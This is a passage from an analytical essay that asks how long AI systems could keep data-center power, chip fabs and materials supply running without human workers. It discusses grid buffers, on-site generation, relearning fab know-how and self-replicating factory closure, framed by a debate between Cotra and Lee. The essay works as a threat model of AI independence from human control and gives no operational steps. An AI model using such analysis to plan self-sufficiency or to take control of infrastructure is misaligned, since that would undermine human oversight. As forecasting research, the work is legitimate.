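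A bigger problem is that reactors are designed to shut down when something goes wrong, and people then have to find the cause before restarting them. Losing the grid usually triggers a shutdown. When the Spanish grid collapsed, the reactors that were running shut down automatically and their emergency diesel generators started, according to Spain's nuclear regulator. Nuclear fuel still needs cooling after a shutdown, and US plants typically store about a week's worth of diesel to power it. The AP1000, a newer design, can cool itself for 72 hours without operators or outside power. Both figures measure how long a plant could stay safe after shutting down, not how long it could keep generating electricity.

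Hydro plants have a better chance of running without people because they need no fuel and operators already run many of them from remote control rooms, which an AI could take over. The water would keep flowing, though a drought or flood could cause problems, and debris would gradually clog the intakes. EIA's estimates include yearly spending on lubricants, filters and dam upkeep, none of which seems urgent in the first few weeks. Hydro plants are also good at restarting a grid after a blackout. *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain*, from the European Union's energy regulator, ACER, reports that hydro plants helped restore supply.

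The same commentator argued that AIs would not need to save the whole grid, because they could start from one working site. That seems right, and it makes a data center with its own power plant especially interesting.

### Power plants at the data center

AI companies have begun building power plants beside their data centers, mainly because a grid connection can take years. In February 2026, *The AI boom is making natural gas great again* (Axios) reported plans for 56 gigawatts at 46 US sites. One gigawatt can power roughly 750,000 American homes. By the middle of the year, Thomas, who runs the research firm Cleanview, counted about 90 gigawatts at 59 sites. Developers had announced 92% of that capacity since the start of 2025.

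Very little of this capacity exists yet. Thomas found only about 2 gigawatts in operation, most of it at the Colossus data centers Elon Musk's xAI built around Memphis, and expected about 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Another tracker, Global Energy Monitor, counted 189 gigawatts of planned gas power for data centers, according to Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026). But only about 30% of proposed US gas plants have gone into operation in the past, and Thomas expects an even lower share this time.

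On-site power makes the operator's job simpler because the plant has one customer and no long transmission lines to repair. Demand can still swing sharply, since thousands of GPUs may start or stop work together, but batteries can respond in milliseconds while the generators catch up. Restarting is also easier. Thomas notes that Caterpillar's gas engines start in under 10 seconds and need no extra equipment for a black start. A site with many small generators can also lose several and keep running.

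The largest turbines are hard to get, so developers are buying whatever is available, including trailer-mounted turbines, rebuilt Boeing 747 engines and hundreds of piston engines. This means a lot more maintenance. At Meta's site in El Paso, Texas, 813 small generators will supply 366 megawatts. If each needed an oil change every 1,000 hours of running, the site would need about 20 a day. Thomas also warns that few of these machines were meant to run almost constantly for years.

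However, robots may be better suited to maintaining 813 identical generators than one huge turbine. An oil change is the same every time, the owner can put the drains and filters where a robot can reach them, and a robot could learn on one machine without endangering the rest. A large turbine needs an overhaul only every few years, but a mistake could cut off most of the site's power. So on-site generation probably makes this tier easier to automate, even though it adds work.

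These sites still need fuel, and nearly all of them will burn gas from pipelines that other people operate. New Mexico recently blocked a pipeline for one of OpenAI and Oracle's largest planned data centers, which put the site's 2027 opening in doubt.

Solar panels and batteries would avoid this problem but take up much more room. A data center with 100,000 GPUs that draws a steady 150 megawatts would need 600 megawatts of panels, if they average a quarter of their rated output. At EIA's figure of 400 acres per 150 megawatts, the panels would cover 1,600 acres, or 2.5 square miles. Running through a 14-hour night would take 2,100 megawatt-hours of storage, about ten times the size of the battery site in the same estimates. Cloudy weeks and short winter days would require more panels and batteries, unless the AI ran fewer servers when power was short. An AI could reasonably do that if no customers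 were waiting, but today's companies have little reason to build this way.

### How long the power would last

Suppose that all physical work stopped, but AI systems had access to the controls. These buffers are rough estimates, since nobody has tried it.

Without people, a data center on the public grid might have power for days to a few weeks. Coal and gas plants would run short of fuel, and storms would bring down lines that nobody repaired. AI operators could make the power last longer by shrinking the grid, perhaps for months if they could keep a line open to a hydro plant. If no AI took over the control rooms, the grid would probably collapse within hours or days, and nobody would be there to restart it.

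On-site gas would probably last days to weeks, because wells, processing plants and pipeline compressors would start to fail. Gas and electricity supplies also depend on each other. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, gas facilities lost electricity while power plants were short of gas. If gas kept flowing, a site with spare generators might run for months before breakdowns and dirty oil shut it down. Some turbines can switch to diesel, but without deliveries the fuel would soon run out.

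A nuclear plant could supply a data center until the plant's first automatic shutdown, which might come within hours if the grid failed or after some weeks if the grid kept working. Refueling sets an upper limit of 18 to 24 months, and few plants would get near it without repairs. A hydro plant with a short, direct line to the data center could plausibly last for months.

Solar with batteries has by far the longest buffer. Dust would cut output, though rain cleans the panels well enough in many places. EIA assumes that batteries lose about 3% of their original capacity each year, so about 70% would be left after a decade. Inverters, which convert the panels' direct current to the alternating current the grid uses, would fail one by one, but a large solar farm has many of them. A data center with enough panels and batteries would probably run out of working servers before it ran out of power.

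## Can machines run a chip factory?

Replacing a data center's worn-out servers takes new chips. Machines already do most of the production work in a modern fab, where a wafer can go through hundreds of steps with hardly anyone touching it. But people still repair the machines, work out why chips are failing and change the process. Robots have barely started doing the repairs. Without those people, a leading fab would probably stop making good chips within days or weeks. AI would lose computing power much more slowly, because the chips already in data centers would keep working.

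### How a wafer becomes an accelerator

A wafer is a thin disc of very pure silicon, usually 30 centimeters across in a leading fab. The fab builds dozens or hundreds of chips on it at once, one layer at a time. ASML's *Strategic report*, from the Dutch lithography company's annual report for 2025, gives the steps for one layer:

1. A machine deposits a thin film of material on the wafer.
2. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, which reacts to light.
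3. A lithography machine shines light through or off a mask, a master copy of the pattern, and so prints the pattern in the photoresist.
4. Baking and developing fix the pattern.
5. Reactive gases etch away the material that the photoresist leaves exposed.
6. For some layers, a machine fires ions into the wafer to change its electrical properties.
7. A machine removes the remaining photoresist.

The fab repeats this for every layer, so a finished chip takes hundreds of steps and up to six months. Between steps, other machines measure the patterns and look for defects. Each layer has to align with the one below, and a slightly misplaced line can ruin a chip.

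The finished processor still needs fast memory beside it. Separate fabs make this high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes as stacks of memory chips. In CoWoS, an advanced packaging method from TSMC, machines mount processors and HBM stacks side by side on a base with very dense wiring. Mistakes here are expensive because one bad connection can waste a whole package of good chips. If a package holds two processors and eight memory stacks, and each attaches correctly 99.5% of the time, about 5% of packages will fail.

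### Why small errors matter

Suppose a wafer goes through 1,000 steps, and each step succeeds 99.9% of the time. If failures are independent and any one of them ruins the wafer, about 37% of wafers survive (0.999^1,000).

| Success at each step | Wafers that survive 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 90% |
| 99.999% | 99% |

In a real fab, many defects ruin only one chip on the wafer, and if the fab catches a badly printed pattern before etching, it can strip the photoresist and print again. But it can't undo a bad etch, so a robot at that step couldn't try again the way Microsoft's usually can when it fails to reseat a plug.

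Large chips are harder to make than small ones because each is more likely to contain a defect. If a wafer has *D* randomly scattered defects per square centimeter, the chance that a chip of *A* square centimeters has none is *e*^(−*DA*). With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, 90% of chips the size of a typical phone processor (about 1 square centimeter) would be free of defects. Only 45% of GPUs would be if each measured 8 square centimeters, which is close to the largest area that lithography machines can print in one piece. Designers can rescue some defective chips by switching off the faulty part. A fab that machines ran rather badly might therefore still produce plenty of small chips, but few large accelerators.

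### What already runs by itself

In a leading fab, vehicles on ceiling tracks carry sealed boxes of wafers from machine to machine. TSMC's *Intelligent operations* describes a transport system that connects several of the company's largest fabs. Software gives each machine its recipe (the temperatures, times and gas flows for a step) and chooses which wafers go next. Scheduling is complicated because TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025.

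Lithography machines also correct themselves. Instruments measure the patterns on finished wafers, and ASML's software calculates adjustments for later exposures. TSMC uses AI to find defects, predict equipment failures and estimate some measurements without taking them. It has begun combining generative AI with its engineers' expertise to find out why a process is drifting.

| Work | What machines do | What people do |
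|---|---|---|
| Moving wafers | Carry them between production machines | Repair the vehicles and tracks |
| Running each step | Load the recipe and adjust for small errors | Write new recipes and approve changes |
| Yield analysis | Find and classify defects | Trace unusual defects to a cause and test fixes |
| Routine maintenance | Predict which parts need attention | Open machines, clean or replace parts, recalibrate |
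| Breakdowns | Help with diagnosis | Find the fault and repair it |
| Gases and chemicals | Pump them to the machines and watch for leaks | Connect new supplies, check purity, fix valves and pipes |

Some of the work in the right-hand column requires no physical labor. For example, a *Yield Excellence Engineer* at TSMC in Arizona must be able to find the sources of defects, design experiments and interpret complicated data, according to the company's job advertisement. A capable AI could do much of that today if it had access to the data. Other tasks, such as cleaning the inside of an etching machine, are physical.

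### How many people a fab needs

TSMC had 90,557 employees at the end of 2025, including 24,917 technicians and 44,690 professionals, a group that includes its engineers. These figures cover the whole company, from research to sales. The best guide to staffing at a single fab is Arizona, where TSMC expects its first three fabs to create 6,000 direct jobs, or about 2,000 each.

Far fewer than 2,000 people are in the building at any one time. TSMC's *Manufacturing Specialist*, another Arizona job advertisement, describes 12-hour shifts that alternate between three and four days a week. That schedule takes four crews to cover every hour of the week. Even if all 2,000 people worked shifts, only about 500 would be there at night, and the real number is probably much lower because many work office hours.

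A fab also relies on people it doesn't employ. ASML's *Customer support* puts the company's support staff at around 10,000 worldwide, for thousands of machines. That is a few people per machine at most, though the newest machines surely get more than average. ASML's *Field Service Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement for Arizona, says that support staff install, test, repair and maintain machines at customers' sites and pass on know-how to customers. Companies that make deposition, etching and inspection machines have their own field engineers.

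A leading fab might need 2,000 to 3,000 people, counting suppliers' engineers, and many of them have years of training. That isn't many people for a factory that can cost tens of billions of dollars, but it is far more than the small permanent staff of a data center.

### Robots and repairs

People still do most preventive maintenance by hand, although it seems well suited to robots because it is regular and technicians know the steps in advance. A 2026 study from SEMI, a chip industry association, found that equipment makers rarely design their machines for robots to work on, according to Shim's summary in *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation*. More than 97% of component logistics, the packing and moving of spare parts, doesn't suit robots either.

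The industry does not expect this to change quickly. In July and August 2025, the groups behind the study surveyed 79 representatives of companies including Intel, Samsung and SK hynix. On average they expected automated maintenance to take 8.23 years, and about half said 10, according to Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Industry*. For now, automated maintenance is limited to "isolated pilot projects," according to a session description from the trade show SEMICON Korea.

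SEMI blames a lack of common standards rather than a lack of technology. Standards would help, since each manufacturer arranges its machines and data differently. But SEMI develops standards, so it has an interest in this explanation, and the technology probably isn't ready either. Robots elsewhere still struggle with jobs as simple as plugging in a cable among other cables.

Several chipmakers have nevertheless announced plans for humanoid robots:

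- Samsung presented an "autonomous fab" in March 2026 in which humanoids inspect equipment. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (2026) reports that Samsung showed this in a digital model of one of its plants.
- STMicroelectronics plans to put more than 100 humanoids in its older European fabs, according to Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe*. In a demonstration video, one of them loaded a box of wafers into a machine.
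- Texas Instruments plans to use humanoids from the Chinese company UBTECH, according to Dallas Innovates' *Texas Instruments To Deploy Humanoid Robots on Its Chip Production Lines*.

These plans are weaker evidence about leading fabs than they seem. Tom's Hardware notes that the most advanced cleanrooms already have hardly any people in them, because their designers automated wafer handling from the start. A humanoid that loads wafers would be doing work that ceiling vehicles already do. A better sign of progress would be a robot that could open an etching machine, replace a worn part and close the machine again without contaminating it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs* quotes an equipment supplier that has introduced what it calls the industry's first collaborative maintenance robot. That is a step in this direction, but the article notes that today's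 robots are best at specific, repetitive tasks.

Chipmakers have a good reason to keep trying. Technicians can contaminate the machines they work on, and they may be exposed to hazardous chemicals. A robot that did the job more cleanly and consistently could increase the number of good chips, and the extra chips would be worth much more to a fab than the technician's wages.

### Could AI learn what fab workers know?

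Running a chip factory takes specialized knowledge as well as manual work. In his debate with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, imagined that everyone in the chip industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know very specific things, such as the settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem. Much of this knowledge is tacit, held by workers but not written down.

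Cotra had two replies. The first was that companies would already have trained AI on this work, because automating it is profitable, so the knowledge would never disappear. The second was that even if the knowledge did disappear, a sufficiently capable AI could relearn the work by reading textbooks and experimenting, even if it did badly at first. In that case, the disagreement is about how long recovery would take.

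Lee doubted that automation would pay so well. It would save the wages of thousands of workers, but he wasn't sure it would make a fab run much faster. He also guessed that fabs had already automated most of their routine tasks. He was right about moving and processing wafers, but people still do routine maintenance by hand. Cotra answered that the larger profits would come from building more fabs, which a shortage of trained people hinders.

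TSMC's experience in Arizona mostly supports Cotra on this. Axios' *TSMC is booming in Phoenix* (2025) reported that the area had far too few qualified workers for the company's plans. TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026) lists labor shortages, visa delays, water and regulation among the main obstacles. More than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers had come to Arizona on three-year assignments that were about to end. In July 2026, TSMC announced plans for several more fabs there, which will need more people.

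When TSMC blamed early delays on a lack of skilled workers, Aaron Butler, the head of Arizona's building trades council, accused it of looking for an excuse to bring in cheaper foreign labor (Taipei Times, 2023). But that dispute was about building the fab and installing its equipment, which takes different skills from running it.

Even if automation pays, an AI needs something to learn from. TSMC has written down a lot. Its employees registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, and it uses software to turn workers' experience into standard procedures. An AI inside the company could read all of this. However, TSMC's training policy assumes that employees get 70% of their learning from experience, 20% from feedback and only 10% from formal training. TSMC's *2026 Technician Apprenticeship Program* gives every apprentice in Arizona a mentor on the job.

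AI could gain this experience too, but only by taking part in the work. It already helps with data analysis, and ASML's field engineers use it to help diagnose machines, but it has hardly begun to take part in manual repairs. The knowledge is scattered among companies that guard it closely, so an AI trained at TSMC might know little about the inside of an ASML machine.

Some fab jobs are easier to learn than Lee's argument suggests. Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC, ASU launch tech training program to meet workforce demand* describes an Arizona State University course that aims to prepare equipment technicians in weeks or months instead of years. Graduates could not run a fab, but they could do useful work under a more knowledgeable person or AI.

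### What Arizona's chips tell us

TSMC's first Arizona fab is evidence that the know-how to run a fab can exist outside the heads of workers in Taiwan. In 2020, TSMC decided to build in Arizona, and the first fab there entered high-volume production in late 2024, according to SemiWiki. In October 2024, the head of TSMC Arizona said that the fab's early yield, the share of chips that work, was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan.

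*TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) gives two reasons for caution. TSMC had already spent more than two years perfecting the process in Taiwan. Also, most of Arizona's early chips were only about 1 square centimeter, while the Taiwanese fabs were also making NVIDIA GPUs of nearly 8 square centimeters. By the formula above, a fab could get 90% yields on the small chips and 45% on the large ones with the same skill.

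The Arizona fab also had plenty of experienced people to train its workers. Engineers came from Taiwan, and TSMC sent early American recruits there to learn. *TSMC hires first recruiting class of 250 employees*, from the Phoenix economic development group GPEC, reports that the recruits trained in Tainan for 12 to 18 months. TSMC had much more trouble with WaferTech, a fab it set up in Washington State in 1996. Patel and colleagues report that it took four years to get operations back to normal there, even with help from headquarters.

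So Arizona is good evidence for Cotra's first reply. Newcomers can learn to run an advanced fab within a few years if experts teach them, and AI might do the same while the experts are still around. Arizona has very little bearing on the second reply, since nobody there had to start from textbooks.

A better test of that is the PAS 5500, an ASML lithography machine from the early 1990s. Nearly all units are still in use, but ASML began to lose the knowledge needed to support them as experienced engineers retired. About ten years ago, the company started a program to recover old documentation, reverse-engineer parts and redesign obsolete electronics, so that the machines can keep working until at least 2035. People can evidently relearn some things from the machine itself. But the PAS 5500 is far simpler than a modern lithography machine, and ASML still had some of its experts.

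Patel and colleagues write that restoring advanced chipmaking from zero would take decades. This is weaker support for Lee than it sounds, because they were discussing the loss of the supply of chips, and "from zero" suggests rebuilding the factories as well. Restoring chipmaking should be easier in Lee's thought experiment, which leaves every machine in place. Patel and colleagues also don't explain how they arrived at the figure.

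An AI relearning the process would be limited by how long wafers take to make. If a full trial takes three months, 20 trials in a row take five years, however fast the AI thinks. It could speed this up by testing a few steps at a time and trying different settings on many wafers at once. Better inspection would also save time, since one of ASML's electron-beam machines can reveal problems up to a month and a half earlier than electrical tests at the end of the line. With working machines, good robots and TSMC's records, a very capable AI would probably need years rather than decades. Without the records or the robots, Lee's estimate looks much more reasonable.

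### How long a fab would run without people

Unlike a data center, a fab can't work around broken machines for long, because every wafer needs every kind of machine. Fabs have several of most kinds, so the first breakdowns would only slow production. But once the last machine of any one kind stopped, the fab could not finish another wafer.

Bad supplies can do damage even faster. The Arizona fab gets its gases from a plant run by Linde, and an outage there recently sent impure gas into the fab. Patel and colleagues report that TSMC had to scrap wafers worth millions of dollars. The fab's quarterly profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million, though TSMC hasn't said how much of the drop the outage caused.

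Fabs also tend to get what they need quickly. ASML fills more than 99% of requests for parts within 24 hours and keeps spares near its customers. A TSMC executive has boasted that in Taiwan the company can get anything it needs within an hour. Such fast delivery gives fabs less reason to keep large stocks of their own.

A fab would stop almost at once if it lost power or received bad gas. With steady power and clean gas, it might make good chips for a few days to a few weeks before worn parts, dirty machines or missing chemicals stopped it. This is a rough estimate, since no company would let a leading fab run down to test it. Most of the wafers inside would never become chips. If each wafer takes three months and the fab runs for two more weeks, it would finish only the 15% or so closest to completion.

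The fab would then start to deteriorate. Without filtered, temperature-controlled air, dust and moisture would get into machines that need to be extremely clean. Unless an AI kept the air and cooling systems running, restarting the fab later would be a harder problem than the one Lee described.

None of this would immediately reduce the number of accelerators in use, and chips in warehouses would add a few. Many accelerators already in data centers would be fairly new. If their number had been doubling every year, half would be less than a year old.

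The chip fabrication tier therefore has a buffer of years, even though the fab might keep running for only weeks. If 10% of accelerators failed beyond repair each year, half would be left after about six and a half years. At 20%, half would be left after about three years. These figures assume that robots maintain the data centers. Without repairs, the buffer would be only one to three years.

An AI that lost its fab workers would have roughly that long to restart production, with less computing power each year. It might manage if relearning the process took five years, provided it could also package the chips and get new wafers, chemicals and spare parts, but if relearning took decades, it would run out of chips first. Even TSMC's Arizona site still gets many of its materials from Asia, and it had no advanced packaging plant of its own when it began high-volume production.

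## How much mining, refining and equipment-making lies behind a chip?

An AI that could run a fab by itself would still need wafers, chemicals and new machines from thousands of other companies. Much of their work is chemistry or precision engineering rather than mining. Driverless trucks and trains already move ore at some of the largest mines, though people still repair the vehicles. Nobody has built a set of machines that can make all of its own parts, and chips would be among the hardest parts to make. If the suppliers stopped work, ordinary stocks would probably keep fabs supplied for weeks or months.

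### From quartz to a wafer

A wafer starts as quartz, one of the most common minerals on Earth. Rubin (2025) describes the steps in *China Plans to Dominate a Key Semiconductor Material*. A furnace removes the oxygen from the quartz, leaving silicon metal that is 98% to 99.5% pure. Chemical plants refine this into polysilicon, usually by turning it into a volatile liquid, distilling it and depositing silicon from it on hot rods. Some producers advertise their polysilicon for chips as 99.9999999999% pure, but Bernreuter Research's *News on semiconductor* dismisses that figure as marketing.

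Wafer makers melt the polysilicon in a quartz bowl called a crucible, dip in a small seed crystal and slowly pull out one large crystal. They then saw the crystal into wafers and polish them. Because the melt is hotter than 1,400°C, impurities in the crucible would leach into the silicon, and each crucible can be used only once. Quartz pure enough for this is rare. Mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply roughly 70% to 90% of it, according to the American Ceramic Society's *Strategic silica sourcing*.

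| Product | Main producers | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| High-purity quartz | Sibelco and The Quartz Corp in North Carolina, Pacific Quartz in China | Dig and crush rock, then purify it with chemicals and heat |
| Polysilicon for chips | A few companies, including Wacker in Germany, Hemlock in the US and OCI in South Korea | Run and repair chemical plants, test purity |
| Wafers | Shin-Etsu and SUMCO in Japan, GlobalWafers in Taiwan, SK Siltron in South Korea, Siltronic in Germany | Grow crystals, saw and polish wafers, maintain the machines |

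According to Goodin (2026), in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, the companies at Spruce Pine crush, wash, scrub and sort the rock they mine, then treat the quartz with chemicals and heat. At least one of them then sends its product abroad for more processing. Sibelco has two plants at Spruce Pine for processing minerals and two more for chemical treatment.

Goodin reports that high-purity quartz has no economic substitute in most of its uses. But an AI that badly needed chips might be willing to pay for cultured quartz, which is grown artificially and costs about $200 per kilogram, compared with at most $12 for natural high-purity quartz. However, makers of cultured quartz often start from a lower grade of natural quartz, mostly from Brazil and Madagascar, so the AI might still depend on mining. China announced large new reserves of high-purity quartz in April 2025,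 but in early tests it was less pure than the quartz from Spruce Pine.

China made 93.5% of the world's polysilicon in 2024, according to Bernreuter Research's *Top Ten Polysilicon Makers Nearly All Chinese* (2025). But solar panels use at least 95% of all polysilicon, and Rubin reports that Chinese companies do not yet dominate the purer grade used for chips. Producers outside China rely on solar sales to keep their large plants profitable. An AI with no customers wouldn't need a profit, but it would inherit plants much bigger than it needed.

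The last step, making wafers, is almost as concentrated. Five companies meet about 75% of world demand, according to Siltronic's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Siltronic, one of the five, has about 4,200 employees. It uses AI to adjust its processes, spot defects and predict which machines need maintenance. It also needs polishing slurry and sawing wire, each with its own suppliers.

All this work produces very little material. SEMI (2026) reported wafer shipments of 3,275 million square inches for the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, a year's worldwide supply would weigh about 15,000 tons, assuming the usual thickness of a 300-millimeter wafer.

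### Photoresist

A handful of chemical companies, nearly all of them Japanese, make the photoresists that fabs spread on wafers for the most advanced chips. The main ones are JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm. Their chemists design a polymer that becomes easier or harder to dissolve after light hits it, blend it with other compounds, and filter out particles and traces of metal. They also adjust the recipe for each chipmaker, because a resist that works well in one process may fail in another.

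A robot could probably do most of the lifting and pouring in a photoresist plant, but detecting a bad batch is much harder. In early 2019, TSMC used photoresist that contained an unwanted polymer and had to scrap many of the wafers. It expected this to cut its sales for the quarter by about $550 million. An AI that made its own resist would need instruments good enough to detect such faults before they ruined wafers. It would also need oil, gas or another source of carbon to make the polymers and solvents.

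### A lithography machine

ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines are probably the hardest machines in a fab to replace. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes how they make their light by hitting tiny droplets of tin with a laser, which turns the tin into plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun. The newest machines do this 60,000 times per second. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, so the machines have to guide it with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has more than 100 precisely engineered layers.

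ASML developed these mirrors with the German company Zeiss. According to longform.social, which draws on ASML's annual report, a Zeiss subsidiary is the only supplier of optics for all ASML's lithography machines. Another German company, TRUMPF, supplies the laser. People at these companies polish and measure mirrors, assemble and align modules, and work out why a new machine isn't performing as it should.

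ASML's *Annual Report 2025* lists 5,100 suppliers, more than 44,000 employees and 535 machines sold. That is over 80 ASML employees per machine sold, not counting suppliers' staff. These figures overstate what an AI would need to copy, because some suppliers surely provide office services and thousands of employees design future machines or look after old ones. Repairs also reduce the need for new parts, and in 2025 ASML reused 90% of the parts returned by customers and its own factory.

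Lithography machines contain computers and sensors, and the chips in those come from fabs that use lithography machines. An AI would therefore have to start building replacement machines while the old ones still worked and it had enough spare chips for the new ones.

### What machines do at mines

Large open-pit mines are much more automated than most factories in this tier. Rio Tinto supervises its iron ore mines in the Pilbara region of Western Australia from a control center in Perth, about 1,500 kilometers away. Automated rigs drill holes for explosives, driverless trucks carry ore out of the pits, and trains about 2.4 kilometers long take it toward the coast with no driver on board. Each train carries about 28,000 tons, nearly twice the weight of all the wafers the world uses in a year.

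Other mine operators are also adopting driverless trucks. In May 2025, the Chinese power company Huaneng put 100 driverless electric trucks, each able to carry about 90 tons, to work at a coal mine in Inner Mongolia. Fortescue, another iron ore producer in the Pilbara, has ordered about 360 autonomous battery-electric trucks. Mines around the world had several thousand driverless trucks by 2025.

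But these trucks still need mechanics to change their tires, repair their engines and replace their sensors. Crews load explosives into the holes that the automated rigs drill, though in some underground mines a worker can now do this from a protected cab instead of standing at the rock face. People also operate most of the excavators that fill the trucks, and geologists decide where to look for more ore. Rio Tinto began testing driverless trucks in 2008 and still employs well over 10,000 people in the Pilbara.

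The Pilbara mines are also unusually well suited to automation. They are huge, their trucks repeat the same routes on private roads, and bringing workers to a remote desert is expensive. The quartz mines at Spruce Pine are far smaller, as are many sources of rare metals. A truck maker has little reason to develop special equipment for a mine that would buy only a few trucks.

### How much of itself can a factory make?

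In 1980, a NASA team studying a lunar factory tried to work out how close it could come to making everything it needed. *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982) presents the team's plan, which began with a 100-ton "seed" factory. As Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe it, robots would dig up lunar soil, and a chemical plant would extract metals and other elements from it. Other machines would cast and cut parts, and assembly robots would put them together under a roof of solar cells. The seed would make 100 tons of its own components each year.

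Closure, the share of its own needs that a system can meet, depends on what one counts. Closure by mass is the share of a new factory's weight that the old factory can supply. Closure by part types is the share of the kinds of parts it can make. A factory that makes heavy steel frames but imports hundreds of kinds of small components could have 99% closure by mass and less than 50% by part types. A factory would lack closure by information if people on Earth had to direct it, even if it made every part. The NASA team also asked whether a factory could make enough of each part, and make it fast enough.

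For an AI, closure by information could come well before the other two, because an AI might understand every step of a production process and still have no machine that can carry it out. The NASA team designed the lunar factory to be controlled by its own computers, though it noted that people on Earth could direct the work instead.

Filling a gap in closure tends to create more gaps, because each new machine has its own parts. Suppose a factory contains 5,000 kinds of parts, and the machines needed to make each kind add 0.9 new kinds on average. Those new kinds need machines too, so the total grows to 50,000. If each kind adds 0.99 new ones, the total reaches 500,000, and if each adds one or more, it grows without limit. For this reason, the 2015 conference paper *Are self replicating machines feasible* recommends standard parts. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle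 (2004) compare the design problem to writing a sentence that correctly counts its own letters, since correcting one count can upset another.

The list must end somewhere, because American factories could make more factories like themselves. But millions of people work in those factories. NASA's team could not say how small a self-sufficient economy of machines could be, and nobody has found out since.

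### What happens with 99% closure

A factory with 99% closure by mass can still grow a lot if it starts with a stock of the parts it can't make. Suppose it weighs 100 tons and has 10 tons of these parts in storage. Every 100 tons of new plant uses 1 ton of the stock, so the factory can add 1,000 tons before the stock runs out, reaching 11 times its starting weight.

If *c* is closure by mass and *s* is the stock as a share of the factory's starting mass, the factory can grow to 1 + *s*/(1 − *c*) times its original size. With a stock of 10%, small differences in closure matter a great deal:

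| Closure by mass | Size when the stock runs out |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 times the original |
| 96% | 3.5 times |
| 99% | 11 times |
| 99.9% | 101 times |

NASA cites earlier studies in which space factories could reach 90% to 96% closure for particular products. Such a factory could only double or slightly more than triple in size. Even at 99% closure, a factory that doubled every year would stall after about three and a half years.

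The same stock would last much longer if the factory only replaced worn-out parts. A 100-ton factory with 99% closure contains 1 ton of parts that it can't make. If those parts last ten years, the factory needs 0.1 ton of replacements a year, and its 10-ton stock would last a century if it didn't deteriorate in storage. An AI could therefore keep itself running with far less closure than it would need to multiply, as Cotra's definition requires it to.

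### Why the last 1% is the hardest

NASA's team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to get every chemical element it needed. A simple factory that used 18 elements would need 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory, while one that used the 84 elements in the team's estimate for US industry would need 2,984 kilograms. But 2 to 14 kilograms would be enough to reach 90% closure in each case. These figures don't apply directly on Earth, which has much richer ores than the Moon, but they show why a design with fewer materials would be much easier to copy.

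The team suggested that it might be better to import the last 5% to 10%, which it called "vitamins." These would be light items that are hard to make, such as chips, ball bearings and precision instruments. A good bearing needs balls that are round to within a fraction of a micrometer, and the machines that grind them also contain precision bearings.

Chemicals can cause similar trouble. The lunar factory would use hydrofluoric acid to extract elements from the soil, but lunar soil contains only 174 parts per million of fluorine. The factory would have to recover nearly all its acid or process a great deal of soil to replace it.

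Freitas and Merkle quote the engineer George Friedman, who put chips at the top of the list of "vitamins", the parts a self-replicating factory has to import, because it takes many tons of equipment to make a few ounces of them. The 1980 study allowed about 7 tons for chipmaking equipment in its lunar seed factory. One EUV lithography machine now weighs well over 100 tons, more than that whole factory. Older, simpler chips could control most robots and pumps, but a large AI model needs far more computing power.

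Closure by mass is therefore a misleading measure for AI. Chips are a small import for a factory that makes solar panels, but an AI runs on them. A system that could make 99.9% of its own mass but no accelerators would eventually have no hardware left to run the AI.

### Can AI's supply chain be separated from the rest of the economy?

In Cotra and Lee's debate, Collier's doubt about where the chip industry ends was partly about incentives. Companies have a strong reason to train AI on the work of a fab, but less reason to train it to make the thousands of obscure components further up the chain. It is unclear, for example, who would pay to automate the factory that makes sawing wire.

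Cotra answered that nobody would have to automate each factory separately, because the wire factory could buy the same general-purpose robots as everyone else. She compared physical work with mental work, where programmers first automated arithmetic and chess with special programs. Later, AI models trained on a very broad range of text learned to code, hold conversations and write essays at about the same time. She expects factory arms and self-driving cars to be followed in the same way by robots that can mine, build, repair machines and handle surprises.

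Lee thought a long tail of physical jobs would remain, spread all over the world. If an AI needs something from a mine in Chile, and machines can do only 99% of the work there, someone has to be in Chile to do the rest. General-purpose robots that could do the last 1% would solve this, but the AI would need some at every site. It could close many sites, though, since it would have no use for most farms, hospitals or clothing factories.

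It might not be possible to shorten the list of different materials by much, though. Freitas and Merkle point to Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which made its own steel, glass and tires about a century ago and came close to full closure for cars. Ford's plantations in Brazil, which they give as the source of the rubber, failed and produced very little. Closure for cars also didn't mean that the complex could make all the machine tools it used. Mining trucks still have natural rubber in their tires, so an AI that ran mines would need rubber trees, a good substitute or a different kind of vehicle.

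General-purpose robots also wouldn't automatically be able to run a difficult chemical process. The Japanese company Tokuyama built a polysilicon plant in Malaysia but never reached its planned output of 20,000 tons a year, according to Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Manufacturers*. OCI, a Korean competitor, bought the plant in 2017 and raised its capacity to 30,000 tons within three years. Tokuyama had plenty of capable workers, so adding more would not have helped much. OCI's success suggests that a very capable AI could solve such problems too, though it might take years at each plant that had them.

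Cotra's answer therefore seems right about labor, if general-purpose robots become good enough. But the AI would still need plants for everything on the list and the know-how to run them.

### How long stocks would last

In late 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded the Spruce Pine area, blocked roads and cut off the electricity, disrupting both high-purity quartz companies. Chen, Thomas and Johnson report in *How has HPQ demand and supply emerged as a hot topic* that this caused no serious shortage, because the industry keeps fairly large stocks, having so few suppliers, and both companies returned to work sooner than people had feared. This suggests that the industry can withstand a short stoppage, but it doesn't show that it could withstand a permanent one.

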